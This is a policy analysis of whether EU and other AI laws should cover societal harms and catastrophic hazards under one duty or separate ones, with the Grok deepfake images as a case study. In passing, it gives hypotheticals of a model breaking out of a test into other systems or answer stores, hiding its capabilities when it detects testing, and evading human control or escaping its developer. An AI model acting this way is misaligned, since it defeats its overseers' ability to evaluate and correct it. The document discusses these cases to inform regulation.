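The Code mentions concentration of power only among the examples that providers draw on during open identification. The taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues lists the concentration of military, economic or political power as its own category, separate from loss of control and discrimination, though it describes all its categories as interconnected.

The persuasion experiments suggest two ways AI could concentrate influence. Wealthy companies, campaigns and governments might get the most persuasive models first and use them against poorer rivals. Even if everyone had equal access, developers could decide which positions their models argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues add that cheap persuasion could help small charities and local campaigners compete with richer organisations, so the overall effect is uncertain.

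Power can concentrate slowly, as one company's model becomes the basis for most of the software that banks, employers and ministries use. It can also concentrate suddenly, if a small group with automated security forces can stage a coup without needing thousands of soldiers to agree. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish both from cases where power passes from people to AI systems. The harm to the public could be much the same, but a law written to keep models obedient would not stop people from using them to seize power.

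Concentration of power also creates a conflict of interest, because the provider may be the organisation whose power is growing, whereas nobody at a provider benefits from an epidemic. Under open identification, the provider is still the first to decide whether that growth is a systemic risk. The AI Office should therefore check these decisions more closely than most, especially when a provider concludes that its own market position is harmless.

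This risk and gradual disempowerment could both lead to irreversible catastrophe, but they fall under the Code's open identification route. The Code's specified risks include manipulation, which is partly societal. Its two routes therefore do not match the division between societal harms and catastrophic hazards.

### Whether the two kinds share causes

Another argument for one duty is that societal harms and catastrophic hazards come from the same faults in AI models. Developers train a model on data but cannot simply read its parameters to find out what it has learned. It may learn to give people lower scores for using a dialect, or to pass a test by breaking into the system where the answers are stored. In both cases the model does something its developers did not intend, and they may not find out until it has caused harm.

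The Code lists discriminatory bias, unreliable performance, misalignment with human intent and resistance to changes in goals together as possible sources of systemic risk. It does not claim that they have one cause, and a single remedy would not fix them all. The table distinguishes between cases in which the model obeys people and cases in which it departs from what they wanted.

| | The model does something nobody asked for | The model does what its user asks |
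|---|---|---|
| Societal harm | It ranks writers of a dialect lower without an instruction to do so | It ranks them lower because the employer wants it to |
| Catastrophic hazard | It breaks out of a test into another company's systems | It helps a novice make a pathogen |

Training a model to follow people's intentions more closely could reduce both problems in the middle column. It would not help with those in the right column, and might make them worse, because a more obedient model would carry out a biased or murderous request more reliably. Teaching the model to refuse such requests would help only if it recognised them, and an employer can disguise a biased instruction as a preference for a certain writing style. Grouping risks by cause therefore puts societal harms and catastrophic hazards together in each group.

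It is easier to find tools that work for both kinds of risk than remedies that do. Kasirzadeh points to interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its results, which researchers first used for social risks and now also use for existential ones. They might use the same tool to find that one model reacts to dialect in job applications and that another has recognised it is being tested and is hiding what it can do. The developer would need different remedies, such as retraining the first model on matched applications and building a more secure test environment for the second. Kasirzadeh says that researchers must still work out what else they need before methods for ethical risks can deal with catastrophic ones.

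Both kinds of risk also spread in similar ways. Hacker and colleagues describe how biased output from one leading model can affect hiring, lending and content moderation at once, because hundreds of products depend on that model. A tendency to evade human control would reach those products the same way. A provider that could quickly correct or withdraw a model for all its customers would be better prepared for either risk. Correcting or withdrawing one model would do less against what Hacker and colleagues call multi-model risk, in which models from different companies fail together because their developers used similar data or designs.

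### What the overlap justifies

The border cases are a good reason for one broad legal definition. With separate definitions, somebody would first have to decide whether manipulation belonged under rights or security, and a provider could use that uncertainty to contest the duty with each supervisor. Gradual disempowerment might meet neither definition. Legislators could avoid that gap by making the definitions overlap, but providers might then have to assess the same risk twice.

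Some risks are still easy to classify, even if the border between the two kinds is unclear. A biased ranking clearly needs different tests and safeguards from a pathogen, with or without a theory of systemic collapse. Legislators can treat such clear cases differently and decide by rule where the doubtful ones belong, as the Code does by listing manipulation among its specified risks.

The overlap is a weaker argument for a single procedure, because one can accept that the two kinds of risk contribute to each other and still think they need different institutions. Kasirzadeh, for example, wants to connect work on social and existential risks but proposes different oversight for them. For decisive risks, she favours central control of advanced AI development, with international monitoring and emergency plans. For accumulative risks, she proposes a network of bodies that watch particular sectors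 and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for signs of a wider crisis.

Assessing one model at a time before its release is also a poor way to detect slow catastrophe. To track it, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions made by AI, and the share of widely read or watched content created by AI. A provider could supply some of this data, but it lacks data on its competitors' customers and on trends across society. Public authorities would have to combine information from many providers with their own statistics on jobs, media and government. Whether the law has one duty or several, the bodies that supervise AI models, online platforms and employers would need to share information.

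## What separate regimes would look like

Several governments already deal with societal harms and catastrophic hazards under different laws. California and New York have passed statutes that cover only catastrophic risk, and Colorado has passed one that covers only discrimination. Britain has a public institute that studies the gravest risks and leaves bias to other bodies. In the EU, legislators could confine Article 55 to catastrophic hazards and leave societal harms to other laws, as the Code's drafters suggested when they took discrimination off the mandatory list. The danger is that, for some harms, nobody who could prevent them would have a legal duty to try.

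### Where other EU laws stop short of the model's developer

In its March 2025 critique, CDT argued that none of those other laws would reliably make model developers assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights. The Commission has since replaced the draft CDT criticised, but CDT's argument applies more strongly to a proposal that would remove societal harms from the duty entirely.

Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to AI systems, the finished products that contain a model, and the Act classifies these systems by use. A recruitment tool is high-risk and carries many obligations, but a general chatbot usually isn't high-risk, even if it steers minority users towards worse-paid jobs when they ask for career advice. A product built on one of the most advanced models can therefore carry almost no obligations about discrimination.

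According to CDT, even the high-risk rules have gaps. Most employers do not have to assess a product's effects on fundamental rights, because that duty covers only public authorities and some private organisations. The firm that makes a hiring tool must manage risks to rights, but only those it can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or by providing technical information. CDT argues that a bias inherited from the model would fall outside this rule, because redesigning the tool would probably not change the model. Another rule requires checks for bias in training data, but it applies to the model's developer only if the same company also provides the high-risk tool.

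CDT overstates the limit on risk management. A hiring firm can't retrain the model, but it can rewrite applications in standard language before scoring them, or buy a different model, and both are design choices. Article 25 of the Act will also require the firm and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access it needs. The better objection is wasted effort, since a thousand firms would each have to find the same bias in the same model when the developer could have found it once. Under the March 2025 draft, the developer had to document its measures for detecting bias but did not have to show them to those firms.

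The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies more directly to developers, because they process personal data when they train a model. A developer can still argue that the finished model is anonymous, so the GDPR does not apply to it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said in a 2024 opinion that regulators must judge this case by case. It listed possible precautions but left developers to work out which they need. The GDPR gives much more protection to someone whose address a model reveals than to someone a model ranks lower because of her writing.

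The Digital Services Act requires an assessment of risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination, but only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. This requirement covers a model developer only if the developer also runs such a service and builds the model into it. The Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest digital companies from abusing their position, does not require an assessment of risks to fundamental rights.

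Under separate regimes, responsibility would be least clear for bias in the model itself that shows up in many ordinary products. Employers would answer for their decisions under discrimination law, and the makers of hiring tools would eventually answer for their tools. But a developer that sold only the model would have no clear duty to test it for bias before release. The Code's open identification of risks at least requires signatories to look for such bias.

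### The postponed rules for high-risk systems

If the EU separated the two kinds of risk, it would have to rely heavily on the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, most of which do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for uses such as recruitment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The legislators explained that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

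Michael McNamara, who helped steer the amendments through Parliament, said in the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement that they created legal certainty while "preserving the AI Act's architecture". That describes the text fairly, but the amendments also make job applicants wait 16 more months for the protections designed for them.

The gap will not close completely on the new date either. If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a hiring tool before then, it may keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A tool that first went on sale in November 2027 could stay outside the rules. The exemption may not last long for tools built on language models, because firms often replace the underlying model and a replacement could count as a significant change, though nobody has tested that yet.

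National authorities will enforce most of these rules, and many countries are not ready. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, citing Politico, reported that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed their authorities fifteen months after the deadline, and that appointments in eleven other countries were temporary.

The Omnibus removed one obstacle to work on bias. Testing for discrimination can require sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, which data protection law normally restricts. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data under strict conditions to find and correct bias, and the Omnibus extended this exception to model developers. But the new article says explicitly that it creates no obligation to look for bias. If discrimination no longer counted as a possible systemic risk, developers would have little legal reason to test for it,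 even though they would be allowed to.

### American laws on catastrophe and on discrimination

Most American state laws on AI concern bias, discrimination or consumer deception, according to *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, a commentary by the law firm Fisher Phillips. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, instead require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents.

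California's statute covers models that could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyber-attack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives the threshold as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which leaves out serious injuries.

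New York's threshold has changed since the law was first signed. The December 2025 version used the term "critical harm" and set the level at 100 deaths or $1 billion. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it but objected that it imposed broad obligations without being specific enough, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It uses California's term, "catastrophic risk", and defines it through similar events, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The threshold that takes effect in January should therefore be California's 50 deaths or serious injuries.

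The New York definition excludes risks from information that is otherwise publicly available. This makes marginal risk part of the legal test, since the definition does not count the risk of a model repeating what people can already find in a library.

Both laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and place the heavier obligations on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut New York's maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million a year. The EU's maximum is 3 percent of turnover or €15 million.

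This clarity narrows what the laws cover. Biased rankings could cost applicants a billion dollars in wages and still fall outside both laws, because lost wages are not property damage and no single incident causes them. Manipulating millions of voters would not normally count either. Gradual disempowerment would probably also be excluded because it can happen without a single incident, so even a statute written only for catastrophes would miss some that develop slowly.

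Colorado's 2024 AI law addressed societal harms rather than catastrophic hazards. As enacted, it required developers and users of AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination where a system makes, or is a substantial factor in, decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. It had no threshold of deaths or damage. Before any of it had applied, legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. In December 2025, President Trump singled it out in his executive order against state AI laws as an example of their faults.

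The two approaches complement each other only partly, because the catastrophe statutes apply to models and the discrimination statutes apply to decisions about people. New York City's rule on bias audits for hiring software, for instance, binds employers and employment agencies. When a general-purpose model passes a bias on to hundreds of tools, the model's developer can detect it, but the American catastrophe laws do not require the developer to look for it.

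### Britain's change of remit

Britain separated societal harms from catastrophic hazards by changing what a public body studies. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. It continued to study risks from chemical and biological weapons and cyber-attacks. It also gained a team, run jointly with the interior ministry, to study the use of AI for crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

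This division only roughly matches the one between societal harms and catastrophic hazards. Child sexual abuse material is a societal harm in this debate, but it stayed within the remit because making it is a crime. Research on persuasion also continued, as the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues show. The remit mainly lost unfairness, which can occur without a criminal and often without bad intention.

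In Britain, bias is therefore handled under equality law and by regulators such as the data protection authority, which can act against an employer. But the institute has agreements with leading developers to test models before release, while those regulators mostly encounter a model later, through the products that contain it. The institute may still notice bias while testing for something else, but it has less reason to follow it up.

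The institute recruited experts through high pay and active headhunting, which a body with a broader remit could also use. It had begun hiring such people when bias was still part of its work. Its success in recruiting, which the Code's chairs praised in their statement on the European Commission's text, is therefore a weak argument for specialised bodies.

The change also shows how easily a government can drop a subject that no statute protects. The institute has no regulation to enforce, so ministers could redirect it by announcement. The Commission could neglect discrimination in practice, but it could not remove fundamental rights from Article 3(65) unless Parliament and the member states agreed.

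### The Grok images as a test case

The clearest recent test of Europe's separate laws began at the end of 2025. Elon Musk's social network X had built in Grok, a chatbot from his company xAI. A new feature let users ask Grok to edit photographs, and many asked it to undress real people, including children. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites a count of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. El Español's *Bruselas lanza otro expediente sancionador contra X por las imágenes sexualizadas generadas* (2026) cites an estimate of 3 million images, including 23,000 of minors.

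| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | The flood of images begins after Musk shares one of himself in a bikini |
| Early January 2026 | A Commission spokesman calls such images illegal; Paris prosecutors widen an inquiry into X |
| 8 January | X restricts the feature |
| 26 January | The Commission opens a formal investigation under the DSA |
| 27 July | The Omnibus, with a ban on such AI systems, enters into force |
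| 2 August | The AI Office gains its enforcement powers over general-purpose models |
| 2 December | The ban starts to apply |

The DSA was the first EU law to produce a formal response, 26 days after the sexual deepfakes began spreading. The Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of putting Grok on its platform. *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (Nairametrics, 2026) reports that the Commission is also examining whether X first submitted the special risk report that the DSA requires for new functions with a critical impact on a platform's risks. X had restricted the feature before the investigation opened, but El Español reports that the Commission considered X's measures insufficient.

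Opening a case quickly is easier than finishing one. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) still treated the investigation of X as undecided in early December, more than ten months after it began. Impatience may be reasonable, but a finding against X could lead to a fine of up to 6 percent of its turnover, and the Commission will want the finding to survive in court.

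Vergnolle found a more basic failure in the three annual systemic-risk assessments X published before the scandal, none of which mentioned Grok as a potential risk. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X's own service or a system related to it, so X should have assessed it under the DSA. If she is right, the law already covered the harm, and X avoided examining it by leaving Grok out. Open identification under the Code has a similar weakness, because a company also decides what belongs in that assessment before any official sees it.

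#### What the systemic-risk duty added

The AI Act's systemic-risk duty made no visible difference. The AI Office could not yet penalise anyone in January, and since then no public step against xAI over the images has relied on Article 55. On the level reading, it is doubtful that the images were a systemic risk, because far weaker models can produce them.

The duty could have added something if the enforcement powers had existed. xAI signed the Code's safety chapter, which lists such images among its examples for open identification. For any newly released model above the threshold, the AI Office could have asked how xAI had considered these images and who was responsible for preventing them. The answer might have revealed how few people worked on safety. Vergnolle cites press reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The developer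 made its staffing and training choices before the platform failed to remove images, and a duty on the developer would direct attention to those choices earlier.

The link between the AI Act and the DSA makes this harder. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, if a very large platform complies with the DSA, officials should presume that a model built into it meets the AI Act's duties, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. The Omnibus likewise makes DSA assessments the "first point of entry" for AI systems within such platforms, though the AI Office can still investigate afterwards. In Grok's case, officials would have started from reports that did not mention it.

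Hacker and colleagues call the case a nearly perfect example of risk from combining a model with a platform, and they propose a "reciprocal" assessment. The platform would study how AI changes each of its existing risks, the developer would study the model as used on the platform, and both would look for risks that neither the model nor the platform poses alone. For example, an image model that posts its results in public under the victim's own photograph poses a different risk from one that serves one user at a time. This proposal would help with honest companies, but if a company leaves its chatbot out of its reports, regulators must first insist that it be included.

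#### The ban

Legislators responded with a prohibition instead of another duty to assess risk. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may sell or use an AI system in the EU to make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, or child sexual abuse material. For sellers, the Omnibus covers systems intended for this purpose and any system where such material is a foreseeable and repeatable result and the seller has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Those steps can include cleaning training data, teaching the model to refuse, and filtering its output.

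The ban has no computation threshold, so it covers the small "nudification" apps that Article 55 does not. Most of these apps also have too few users to fall under the DSA's rules on systemic risk. National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement. The Brussels Times reports that people can also complain to them or go directly to court.

Its supporters and critics disagree about whether it was necessary. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped draft it, told Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) that the Commission had lacked the tools, and perhaps the determination, to deal with the problem. Vergnolle doubts that new provisions are better than vigorous enforcement of existing ones. Her case is stronger on Grok, because the DSA already applied to X, while Lagodinsky's is stronger on the apps. Both new and existing provisions need enforcement, and on the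 first day nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still accessible, according to a German think tank that UA.News cites.

Eleven months from scandal to ban is fast for EU legislation. This was partly luck, because the Commission had proposed the Omnibus before the scandal and negotiators could add the ban to it. The harm was also easy to describe, and almost nobody defended it. Dialect bias in recruitment is harder to address, because discrimination there is already illegal and another ban would not make it easier to detect.

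### Three designs

Legislators can combine these elements in roughly three ways. An undivided duty would put societal harms and catastrophic hazards on one mandatory list, and every provider would have to assess them by the same criteria. A duty with a mandatory core, as under the present Code, names some risks that every provider must assess and requires providers to search for others. Two separate duties would each have their own tests, staff and threshold.

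| | Undivided duty | Mandatory core | Two duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps | Few among covered models | Risks outside the core depend on the provider's search | Border cases may fall between the duties |
| Duplication | Little | Little | Considerable for models under both |
| Expertise | Uniform criteria may suit neither kind of risk | Specialists can work in one office | Specialists are easier to organise but may not share findings |
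| Political durability | An attack on one part can weaken the whole | The core is secure; other work may shrink quietly | Each duty survives or fails alone |

#### Gaps

The undivided duty leaves the fewest gaps among the models it covers, because a provider could not rule out discrimination at the start. But any list of risks is incomplete, and gradual disempowerment appeared on none of the Code's mandatory lists, so even under this duty providers would need to look for unlisted risks. If the computation threshold stayed the same, an older model below it would remain outside the duty unless the Commission designated it, even if half of Europe's hiring tools relied on that model.

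Two separate duties could cover that model. The duty on catastrophic hazards could apply according to a model's capability, and the duty on societal harms could apply according to its reach, such as the number of people whose job applications or loans it helps to decide. Being able to use different criteria is the best argument for separation. A new model with a thousand users may be dangerous if it can help make a pathogen, but it would have very little effect on fair hiring across Europe.

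Hacker and colleagues propose defining systemic risk by the harm and choosing the covered models separately. This would allow a different threshold for each kind of risk without dividing the law, though they don't propose one. They also point out that the DSA already makes a broadly similar separation, since it has a size threshold for platforms but doesn't require a risk to be specific to the most advanced ones.

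If legislators changed the definition but kept the present threshold, Article 55 would cover no additional models, and the provider of the older hiring model would still have no duty. Providers of models already covered, however, could no longer dismiss discrimination on the ground that weaker models discriminate too. That would repair the main weakness of the mandatory core, though providers would still be free to judge whether the harm is large enough.

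Hacker and colleagues think false statements and environmental damage can also be systemic risks, so their wider definition would give providers more risks to assess. Anyone persuaded by the dilution argument will see this as a reason to keep the list of core risks short and apply lighter tests to less urgent ones.

The border between two separate statutes matters more. California's law shows what happens when a precise definition excludes some risks and no other law covers them. If legislators chose this design, they could reduce the danger of such gaps with a rule that any large-scale risk outside the catastrophe statute falls under the societal one. Manipulation would then be covered even if regulators disagreed about which type of risk it was.

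#### Duplication

A developer under two duties would give two sets of officials access to the same model and describe the same safeguards twice. The Grok case shows similar overlap, since the same images can now raise questions under the DSA, the ban, national criminal law and possibly Article 55. The Omnibus requires authorities to consider one another's fines so that the total stays proportionate.

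Sharing information is the more serious difficulty. Under the Omnibus, authorities may use what they learned under the DSA to enforce the AI Act, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. This protects companies from being penalised for one purpose using documents they handed over for another. But an official who finds evidence of a biased model in a platform's report may have to request it again under the other law. Two new duties would need a better arrangement, such as automatic sharing of test results with limits on how they can support a fine.

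The single-duty designs avoid most of this duplication for model providers, but not for a company like X, which is a platform and is also linked to a developer through xAI. Some duplication is unavoidable there and may be useful, since a second regulator can notice what the first missed.

#### Expertise

Pathogen trials and hiring tools need different specialists under any design, but the AI Office could have a team for each under a single law. Dividing a unit of about 40 people between two agencies would leave each with too few people to do much.

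A separate regulator for societal harms would have an advantage if it were an equality body or labour inspectorate rather than a second AI agency. Such bodies know how employers discriminate and can obtain records that model providers never see, which is where the Code's shared procedure is weakest. Their knowledge could be used without a new statute, because the Omnibus clarifies that authorities protecting fundamental rights can request documents from the regulators that supervise AI systems, and that the two must cooperate. So far this concerns AI systems more than models, but legislators could extend it.

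New York put its new office for frontier models inside its Department of Financial Services, which has experience supervising large companies but little experience with biology. An office's place in government evidently doesn't determine its expertise, and its ability to hire matters at least as much.

#### Political durability

Separate protections against societal harms have not proved durable so far. The EU postponed its rules on recruitment software, Colorado postponed its law on discrimination, and Britain dropped bias from its institute's work. Laws on catastrophe can be weakened too. New York's governor narrowed her state's law and cut its penalties, but she signed it, and it is due to apply within weeks.

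These cases have different causes, and a few examples cannot establish a rule. The Omnibus is the closest comparison, because the same legislators amended the same Act at the same time. They postponed the high-risk rules but not the systemic-risk duty, which became enforceable in August 2026 as planned. The broad duty therefore still gave some legal coverage to discrimination while the dedicated rules were postponed. A civil-rights group has good reason to defend that coverage, even though providers can still argue their way out of it.

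Covering societal harms and catastrophic hazards in one law could also weaken efforts to prevent catastrophes. American officials have attacked the DSA as censorship, and El Español reports that the US restricted travel by Thierry Breton, the former commissioner behind the DSA. If they came to see Article 55 as another law about speech, efforts to reduce weapons risks could suffer in the dispute. A separate catastrophe statute might be easier to defend in Washington. The risk is real but hard to measure, and the Commission has so far used its new powers mainly on security, where an accusation of censorship is least convincing.

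For the EU as it stands, the mandatory core is the best of the three designs, provided that legislators or the AI Office make it harder for providers to escape the duty at the end of open identification. The undivided duty would impose criteria that fit discrimination badly. Two duties would be attractive if the one on societal harms applied to model developers, had its own threshold based on reach, and had regulators able to obtain employers' records. None of that exists yet, and the high-risk rules that come closest start in December 2027. If legislators want two duties, they should have the one on societal harms working before they narrow the existing duty.
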